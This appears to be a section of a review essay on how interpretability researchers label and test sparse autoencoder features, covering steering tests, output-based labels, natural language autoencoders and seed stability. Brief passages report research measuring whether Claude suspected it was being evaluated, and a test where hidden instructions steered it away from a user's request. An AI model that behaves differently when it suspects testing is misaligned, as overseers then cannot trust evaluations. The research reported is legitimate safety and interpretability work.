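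That last comparison shows that the labels were poor guides to which neurons mattered, because another way of choosing neurons worked much better. Without it, the poor results could have been explained by the neurons themselves, since Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior. The result doesn't carry over directly to SAE features or to labels from newer models.

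The team also had to decide what each label covered. More than 30% of the labels in the OpenAI collection contained the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether one label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", includes question marks. The researchers sensibly left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, but this makes the accuracy figures depend partly on how they read the labels.

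### Labels written from the output

If labels based on activating text predict a feature's effects badly, researchers can write labels from the effects instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. VocabProj uses the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses, similar to the list on a feature dashboard. TokenChange holds the feature at a high value on 32 random pieces of text and records which tokens' logits change most. With both methods, a language model writes a label from the tokens.

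To test a label, the team steered the feature on three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four strengths each, then did the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini read the label and the three sets of texts and picked the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. The team set each strength to change the model's next-token predictions by a fixed amount, which avoided choosing strengths by eye for each feature. It still had to choose the amount, and larger amounts produced more garbled text.

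For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly for 49.2% of the labels written from top examples, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. Combining the three kinds of evidence added another 6 to 10 points. But for the equivalent features in GPT-2 Small, all three methods scored between 42% and 45%.

This test does little to penalize overly broad labels. A judge could use the label "sports" to pick out the texts of a tennis feature from those of two random features, just as "stop" was enough to reject random texts in detection. The judge was still wrong about half the time, which suggests that many labels gave little information about the feature's effect, or that the steered texts had no clear theme.

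Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input and output labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both input and output tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and for another 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. One feature, for example, activates on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war, which makes sense given phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The boundaries between these groups are probably rough, since the two researchers in the September 2026 study of input and output descriptions often disagreed about a similar classification.

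Labels written from the output can help with features that have no activating examples. The team took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as never active and built new prompts from the tokens these features promote and suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the main stream and 9% of those from the blocks of neurons. In most cases, a single token right after the marker that opens a text was enough. This shows that the features can be active, but such an odd prompt is weak evidence of what they do in ordinary text.

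Liu and Deng went further and judged features from the model's weights alone, without activating examples or steered text. They call a feature semantic if the tokens it promotes pass three tests:

- **Spelling:** the top ten tokens are mostly variants of one another, such as "http" and "HTTP". The measure is Levenshtein distance, which counts the letters one must change, add or remove to turn one token into another.
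- **Similarity to the model:** the model represents the top ten tokens by vectors that point in similar directions.
- **Concentration:** within the top 100 tokens, a few receive most of the effect.

The cutoff for each test is the median for the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Half of that layer's features therefore pass each test, so "semantic" means more coherent than a typical feature in that layer. The spelling test also favors some kinds of meaning over others. A feature that promotes "mortar" and "limestone" might fail despite its obvious theme, while one that promotes "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust" passed, even though "trust" is the opposite of the other two.

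The language model Llama 3 70B judged the same token lists without being shown which features had passed. Its agreement with the three tests averaged a kappa of 0.83. Half of the features had passed, so chance agreement would be 50%, and this kappa means the model and the tests agreed on about 92% of features. The tests are therefore a good substitute for this judge, but the comparison doesn't show whether people would agree with the tests.

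Liu and Deng then ablated 100 semantic features per layer, each on the text that activated it most. They paired each one with a feature that had failed the tests but was active on the same token. Ablating the semantic feature had the larger effect on the logit of its top token in 88–100% of pairs. Median changes ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. This result is almost guaranteed in the last layers, because the team had selected features that point strongly at particular tokens. It is more informative in earlier layers, where later processing could have canceled the effect.

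### Coffee, coffins and tennis

To test most labels, someone has to read the steered model's output. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt repeated some of Anthropic's experiments but used Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used published SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

The basic results supported the label of a layer 18 feature, "mentions of coffee and related terms". The feature was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when the feature was turned up. Turning the feature down changed "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural" in a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

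Another feature, in layer 29, has the label "references to coffee" but is active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". The team gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Normally the model wrote about a coffin, but with the feature strongly suppressed it used words like "casket" instead. A label about coffee doesn't predict this, and neither does one about burial, since caskets belong at funerals too. The intervention shows that the feature is about a string of letters, and reaching that conclusion takes very little judgment.

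Other results are harder to interpret:

| Feature's label | Prompt | Without steering | Weaker steering | Stronger steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer (strength 1) | Tennis (strength 2) |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | Coffee (strength 5) | Hot tea, then coffee (strengths 6 and 8) |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin (strength 2) | American robin (strengths 5 and 10) |

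Someone who steered the tennis feature only at strength 1 would reject its label, but at strength 2 they would accept it. People could also disagree about whether a robin matches "pigeons and airborne topics". All the texts came from one fixed random seed, with settings that leave some of the wording to chance, so the switch from baseball to soccer could be luck. Repeating each prompt many times and counting the answers would help.

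The team also found that steering worked best in the model's middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it tended to have little influence. A good label could therefore fail a steering test just because of the layer the feature is in. These are impressions from selected examples, and the team did not estimate how often labels fail.

The labels also did not distinguish well between similar features. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, and the team chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "Urban roast bar" for cafés and coffee culture. If the labels were precise, each feature should be the most active of the five on its own terms. Only two were, and chance alone would give about one. The test was poorly suited to at least one feature, whose label is about drinks, particularly wine and coffee. That feature is active mainly after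 phrases like "cup of", even in "cup of poison", so it was unlikely to be the most active on a list of isolated terms.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt concluded that researchers should pay less attention to what activates a feature and more to what happens when they change it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) supports this conclusion with a mathematical argument about methods that select features by how closely their activations track a behavior. Suppose two features are always active together at the same strength, but only the second affects the output. Both track the output equally well, so researchers can't tell which one matters just by observing them, but they can by ablating each in turn.

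Guo and colleagues prove a more general result. For a broad class of possible models, activations and outputs on ordinary text don't determine the size of an intervention's effect, or even whether it is positive or negative. The exception is an intervention whose average change is a combination of differences that already occur between those texts. The model's weights provide the missing information, because they let researchers calculate a gradient, which shows how fast an output changes as the activation vector changes. For a small intervention, the average effect is approximately:

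$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(\mathbf{x})\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{x})\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, ∇*F* is its gradient, and Δ(**x**) is the change to the activation vector.

The team tested this on four models. When ablating a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases. A straight-line fit to the feature's activations was right in only 17–35%. It did worse than guessing, partly because it used only the last token and often predicted no effect, which counted as wrong.

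In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, but ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so the 23rd feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

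The gradient is reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their highest observed activation, the prediction was off by more than half its size in most cases. Templeton and colleagues used the same strength to turn up the transit infrastructure feature, which changed Claude's advice for reaching a nearby grocery store from walking to walking across the bridge. Researchers have to run the model to see the effect of steering this strong. The gradient also can't supply a label, because it shows only how much a feature affects an output that someone has already chosen to measure.

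### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Anthropic has also tried describing a model's activity without using features at all. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public summary of this work, the company wrote that SAEs and similar tools "don't speak for themselves". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to translate between its activation vectors and ordinary text:

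1. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
2. The second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when this vector is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained, where **h** is the original vector, **ĥ** the reconstructed one and **h̄** the average over all vectors:

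$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the description, but it can rise even as the text becomes unreadable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and listed the information a language model would most need to predict the next words. The final descriptions kept the style of these summaries, which they acknowledge introduce unknown biases. A person's idea of a good explanation, written into Claude's instructions, therefore influenced the descriptions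 before training on reconstruction began.

Several checks suggest that the descriptions mean what they appear to mean. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so the verbalizer's exact wording probably did not carry hidden information. The team also used edited descriptions to steer Claude Opus 4.6. In a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activity. About half the time, the steered model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

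That edit might just have promoted the word "mouse". In another test, a user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became more common. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using, because the edit didn't name the desired answer. But the model's preference for even numbers was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

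The descriptions also contain many false statements, which did not become less common as reconstruction improved. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text never mentions. Such a detail may still help the reconstructor because it points to the right subject. On average, removing true statements harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. The team recommends reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighboring tokens.

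With this approach, readers don't have to find what a set of examples has in common, but they still have to judge which statements to believe. When the team measured whether Claude suspected that it was being tested, a language model had to separate descriptions that expressed this suspicion from those that only described a task's format. It counted "2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context" as suspicion but did not count a reference to an Indian chemistry exam. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model's classifications 97% of the time.

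That agreement shows that the grader applied the researchers' rule well, but not that Claude suspected a test. The measure's response to changes in the situation is better evidence of suspicion. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations, and steering Claude toward or away from the idea of being tested moved it in the expected direction. The measure can therefore help compare situations, but it doesn't show how strongly Claude suspected a test in any one of them.

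The descriptions might also help with labeling SAE features. In a small informal experiment from 2026, posted on an online forum, a language model labeled 40 random features of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using either each feature's top five examples or natural language autoencoder descriptions of the activity at those examples. Both kinds of label scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing. This may partly be because the test examples ranked 6th to 15th by activation, and for at least one feature these had little in common with the top few. The features may also be part of the problem, since Meng and colleagues saw no coherent pattern in most of the features they inspected from a Gemma 3 model of the same size.

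## Whether a feature has one correct label

A feature may not have a single best label, although researchers usually look for a better one when a label fails a test. The texts that activate a feature can fit several labels equally well, and training the SAE again may produce different features.

### Labels that fit the same texts

Suppose that a rater sees ten texts that activate a feature, each about Athens, Paris, London, Stockholm, Amsterdam, Berlin, Helsinki, Rome or Moscow. At least three labels fit all ten, but they lead to different predictions for an eleventh text about Barcelona and a twelfth about Tokyo:

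| Label | The ten texts | Barcelona | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "European capitals" | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| "European cities" | Active | Active | Inactive |
| "Cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics" | Active | Active | Active |

If the feature is active on the Barcelona text, "European capitals" is wrong, and the rater can use the Tokyo text to choose between the other two labels. If it is inactive, "European capitals" still fits, but so does "European capitals that have hosted the Summer Olympics". To choose between those, the rater needs a text about Lisbon, which has never hosted the Games. A rater who has only considered "European capitals" also has little reason to think of testing Barcelona.

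Incompatible explanations can fit all the available evidence equally well, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) takes the idea from W. V. Quine and describes it as a problem throughout interpretability. More evidence narrows the choice slowly. If a label doesn't fit 5% of the texts that activate a feature, a random sample of ten will include no exceptions about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A rater would need to read 59 texts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one exception.

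Two different labels might fit exactly the same texts, no matter how many a rater collects. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) compares this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but yield the same predictions. Intervening on a feature can sometimes help a rater choose between such labels, because labels that fit the same inputs may imply different effects on the model's output.

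Another way to choose is to prefer the label that covers the most observations in the fewest words. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities, so "European capitals" is better than a list of nine cities. But how short a label is depends on the reader's vocabulary. A programmer needs only the word "Base64", while most other people would need a paragraph of explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) and conclude that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts its reader already has.

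### Training the same SAE twice

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed, keeping the data and their order the same. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

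For SAEs with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared. An earlier EleutherAI write-up gave 53% for the same kind of SAE, so the exact share is uncertain. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these unshared features had good labels. One was "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a detection score of 0.865. Its closest available partner in another SAE had a label about characters inside longer words, often in other languages. Paulo and Belrose picked such pairs to show that they exist, so these examples don't indicate how common such pairs are.

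The Supreme Court label may still describe its feature perfectly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends separating two senses of "feature", the vehicle (the thing in the network that carries a meaning) and the content (the meaning itself). The missing counterpart casts doubt on whether this direction is a natural unit of the language model, and a better label would not remove that doubt.

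Smaller SAEs are more repeatable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an average of 93.3% of the features in a 15-feature SAE matched across five seeds. Peng and colleagues found matches for 91.8% of the features in an SAE with 512 features, 87.0% in one with 4,096 and 54.5% in one with 32,768, although the largest also used twice as many features at once.

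The type of SAE matters too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained many SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

| SAE type | Features active per token | Fraction of variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
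|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the SAEs that best reconstructed the model's activity were also the least repeatable. More training reduced the unstable share of TopK features until it leveled off at about 8%.

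Unstable features also mattered less to the model. Removing them harmed reconstruction and prediction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Of their labels, 38.9% contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the labels alone with 88% accuracy. A label about a fragment of a word is therefore a mild sign that the feature may not appear in the next run.

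Researchers may not need a second run to identify stable features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, predicted stability from six statistics of a single SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its nearest neighbors. Features with closer neighbors tended to be more stable, though the team had expected the opposite.

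Even matched features may need different labels. Lim and colleagues found that matched pairs were active on nearly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. But when Li (2026) removed matched features from image models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, the effects were similar for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. Li also planned to test whether matched features keep their names across SAEs, but could name too few features using the available object annotations.

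### Two readings of one vector

A single SAE can also describe the same activation vector in more than one way. For example, an SAE might have three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the vector is (1.6, 0.8) after subtracting the bias, the first two features reproduce it exactly with activations of 1.6 and 0.8, and the first and third do so with activations of 1 and 1.

If the labels are "sport", "money" and "sponsorship", the vector can be read as either sport and money or sport and sponsorship. A penalty on the sum of the activations favors the second reading, because its activations sum to 2 rather than 2.4. A rule that allows two active features favors neither. The SAE's encoder produces only one set of activations, so users never see the alternative. But another encoder for the same directions could make "money" inactive on this text, which would change the examples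 people use to label that feature.

### Measuring consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a main test of an SAE. They measure it with the pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\bigl|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_j)\bigr|$$

Here **d**ᵢ and **d**′ⱼ are feature directions from two SAEs with *n* features each, and *M* is a one-to-one pairing. The result is the average similarity under the best pairing. TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M reached 0.80, which Song and colleagues offer as evidence that consistency is achievable.

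The 0.80 figure is an average similarity, not the share of features that are the same. In Song and colleagues' data, about one pair in six had a similarity below 0.58. Common features matched better than rare ones, with averages rising from 0.514 in the rarest group to 0.964 in the most common. The team also found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. One possible reason is that the standard SAEs Song and colleagues used had many rarely active features, which pulled down the average.

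The team also has a mathematical argument. If every vector is an exact sum of at most *k* features, no two such sums coincide, and the data are varied enough, two SAEs that reconstruct everything perfectly must have the same directions, apart from order and scale. The theorem's set of sufficiently varied examples has this size for a dictionary of *d* features:

$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

The team's toy problem, with 16 features and three active at once, needs 940,800 examples to meet the theorem's condition. TopK SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly from 50,000, so the condition is stricter than necessary. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the required number of examples has more than 360 digits. Real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers have a poor understanding of whether the dictionaries SAEs learn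 meet the conditions for a unique solution. The theorem shows that consistency is possible in principle but can't guarantee it for a language model.

Features that differ between training runs can still be correct. In another artificial test, the SAE had 160 features for 80 true ones. Its directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. Because the SAE had more features than it needed, each run had several good candidates for the same true feature, and two runs could end up with different ones.

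Song and colleagues also had a language model label both features in each pair, then had the two labels rated from 1 to 10 for similarity in meaning. The average rating rose from 1.71 for pairs with the least similar directions to 8.28 for pairs with the most similar. This suggests that labels can often carry over between runs when the directions match closely, at least if the same method writes both labels.

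Song and colleagues respond to researchers who think interpretability can be good enough without consistency. They say a single run is fine for exploration, but they want a measured level of stability for claims about causes or safety. That is reasonable, but the right unit to measure may be larger than a single feature. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs lay in much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differed.

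Bhalla, Fel and colleagues give a possible explanation in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). Language models represent some concepts as curves or surfaces, such as a circle for the days of the week. One SAE might place a feature at Tuesday and another between Tuesday and Wednesday. Both SAEs could describe the circle well, and "Tuesday" and "early in the week" could each be a correct label for its own feature. Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who inspects one such feature alone may find no meaning in it, or a spurious one.

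### What would make a label correct

Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more than expert judgment, treating it as the standard. Labels are meant for people, and researchers check automated scores against human judgment, so much of a score's authority comes from that judgment. Experts can also notice things that no one built into a test, such as the six spaces in a base64 token. But Anthropic's researchers misread features involved in addition and discovered this only by plotting every case. Their labels were mistaken, so expert judgment cannot be what makes a label correct.

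Others hold that a label is correct if it predicts activations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* quotes a 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues that measures a feature's interpretability in this way. Anyone can repeat such a test, and even a label that an expert is confident in can fail it. But labels with different meanings can predict the same activations, and the test doesn't measure the feature's downstream effects, as the SAE with the shuffled decoder showed.

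Under the causal view, a label must describe what a feature does in the model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt adopt a definition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, in which part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and if changing it changes the concept's role in the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends testing whether a feature is necessary for a behavior, sufficient for it and specific to it. These tests can rule out a feature that accompanies the behavior without causing it.

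But a feature can fail the necessity test because other features carry the same information. The two-part definition also works poorly when what activates a feature differs from what it promotes. The feature that activates on business competition and promotes the concept of war could reasonably be labeled by either, but under this definition it doesn't clearly represent either concept. Causal evidence narrows the choice of labels but doesn't eliminate it, because someone still has to put the effect into words.

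On the fourth view, labels are tools. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the right level of detail depends on whether someone wants a crude intervention, a guarantee about performance or scientific understanding. *Causality is Key* connects this view to constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science in which theories should predict what people can observe but need not describe hidden reality. The view fits the feature for "the" in mathematics, which has two good labels that suit different uses.

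The weakness of this view is that usefulness has to be tested too. Someone who needs a label for monitoring must find out whether the feature is active on the relevant texts, and someone who needs one for steering must measure the feature's effects. The purpose can determine which test matters, but a test is still necessary. A person who finds a label on Neuronpedia may also need it for a different purpose from the one it was written or generated for.

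### Reading features as a skill

If experts see more in a dashboard than they can explain, written rules will miss part of what they do. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge for such abilities. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Collins (2000) defines it as knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulas, diagrams or instructions.

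Collins's example is a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. For about 20 years, a team in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million, while laboratories elsewhere could not get above about 50 million. In 1999, after a series of visits between Moscow and Glasgow, the Glasgow team measured more than 100 million. They had learned by working beside a Moscow researcher to hang the crystal on a very short thread and to keep making tiny adjustments for days before believing a result. A published diagram showed a short thread, but readers could easily have taken the diagram for a schematic.

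Reading features may involve similar knowledge. Bricken and colleagues' 14-point rubric covers how to score an interpretation, but not how to find one. It doesn't mention decoding a string, suspecting the way the text is split into tokens, or continuing when a feature looks like noise. Collins uses the term "mismatched salience" for tacit knowledge that the expert doesn't realize needs saying and the learner doesn't know to ask about. Much of this knowledge could go into a better guide once someone notices it.

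To test for such a skill, researchers could give one group of beginners a written guide and let another group spend the same time working with an experienced labeler. Both groups would then label new features, and other people would use the labels to predict activations and the effects of interventions. If the second group's labels still led to better predictions after the experts had improved the guide, the skill would probably be partly tacit. The existing rating studies don't make this comparison. Human labels did beat machine labels on simulation, but extra care or time could explain that just as well as tacit skill.

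The comparison with sapphire also has a limit. Collins notes that mistakes in that experiment usually make the value too low, so a high value was good evidence of skill. But mistakes in reading features can easily produce a meaning that isn't there, as when the BERT annotators saw patterns in random sentences. An expert who finds meaning where others don't may therefore be more skilled or more easily misled.

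Disagreement between two experts leads to a circular problem that Collins describes in *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (Physics Today). Scientists can't tell whether a failed replication refutes a result unless they know the work was done well, and the skill involved is hard to verify. The experts can avoid this problem by predicting activations on new texts, because the result doesn't depend on either expert's reputation.

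### Whether automated scoring fixes one group's habits

Automated scoring turns part of this skill into a procedure that anyone can run, but it can only include what its designers thought to put in. The worry that it standardizes their habits can be laid out in steps:

1. The texts that activate a feature fit several labels, so the designers of a score must favor some over others.
2. They do this through their choice of examples, written rules and inactive texts.
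3. Other researchers use the scores to choose labeling methods and to train new labelers, so later labels follow the same preferences more closely.
4. The designers are a fairly small group and share much of their software and many of their conventions.
5. A high score may therefore show only that a label follows this group's habits.

The first two premises are well supported, since anyone can read the preferences in the prompts. There is some evidence for the third, as Meng and colleagues trained their labeler only on labels that had passed their own judge. The fourth is plausible because many studies use EleutherAI's software or Neuronpedia's labels, though shared software doesn't prove that people think alike.

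But the conclusion goes too far. In Paulo and colleagues' test, random labels scored close to chance on detection, well below real labels. Designers' habits can't explain this difference by themselves, because the activations come from the model. The argument is stronger for a choice between two labels that both fit fairly well, such as a narrow one and a broad one.

Defenders of automated scoring can reply that every measurement needs conventions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out, no one disputes that the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is conventional. The main entry, *Measurement in Science*, describes a convention that goes beyond the choice of units. In Hans Reichenbach's view, scientists can't verify that a measuring rod keeps its length when they move it, because an undetectable force might distort everything equally, so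 they adopt constant length as a rule.

Shared conventions also make errors easier to find. Chen could find the shortcut in Neuronpedia's tests because the tests were public and the software prepared them all the same way. If every laboratory had judged labels by eye, each might have had its own bias, and no one could have traced it to a line of code. This is a strong reason to publish a standard test, though it doesn't show that any particular standard is good.

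Detection scores also differ from temperature scales in that no formula converts a score based on random texts into one based on similar texts. Celsius and Fahrenheit are convertible and put any two objects in the same order, but changing the inactive texts can change how labels rank. The label "stop", for instance, tied for first place with random texts and came last with harder ones. Choosing the inactive texts is therefore partly a decision about what the score measures.

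A consistent convention can still give the wrong answer. If a thermometer always reads two degrees low, repeating the reading won't reveal the fault. Realists about measurement argue that scientists' efforts to reduce error make sense only if there is a real value to approach. People who find a fault in a scoring test reason similarly, since they assume the feature has some behavior that the score misrepresents. That behavior can be real even if several labels describe it equally well.

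The usual way to find such a fault is to compare different kinds of test. Agreement between a prediction test, an intervention and a reader who has not seen the prompts is better evidence for a label than agreement between two scorers that use the same examples and instructions. The same caution applies to Song and colleagues' comparison of labels across seeds. Suppose two training runs both produce the addition feature that Anthropic's researchers first took for "sums ending in 5". A language model that reads only ordinary text might well give both copies that label, and the labels would then be scored as fully consistent.
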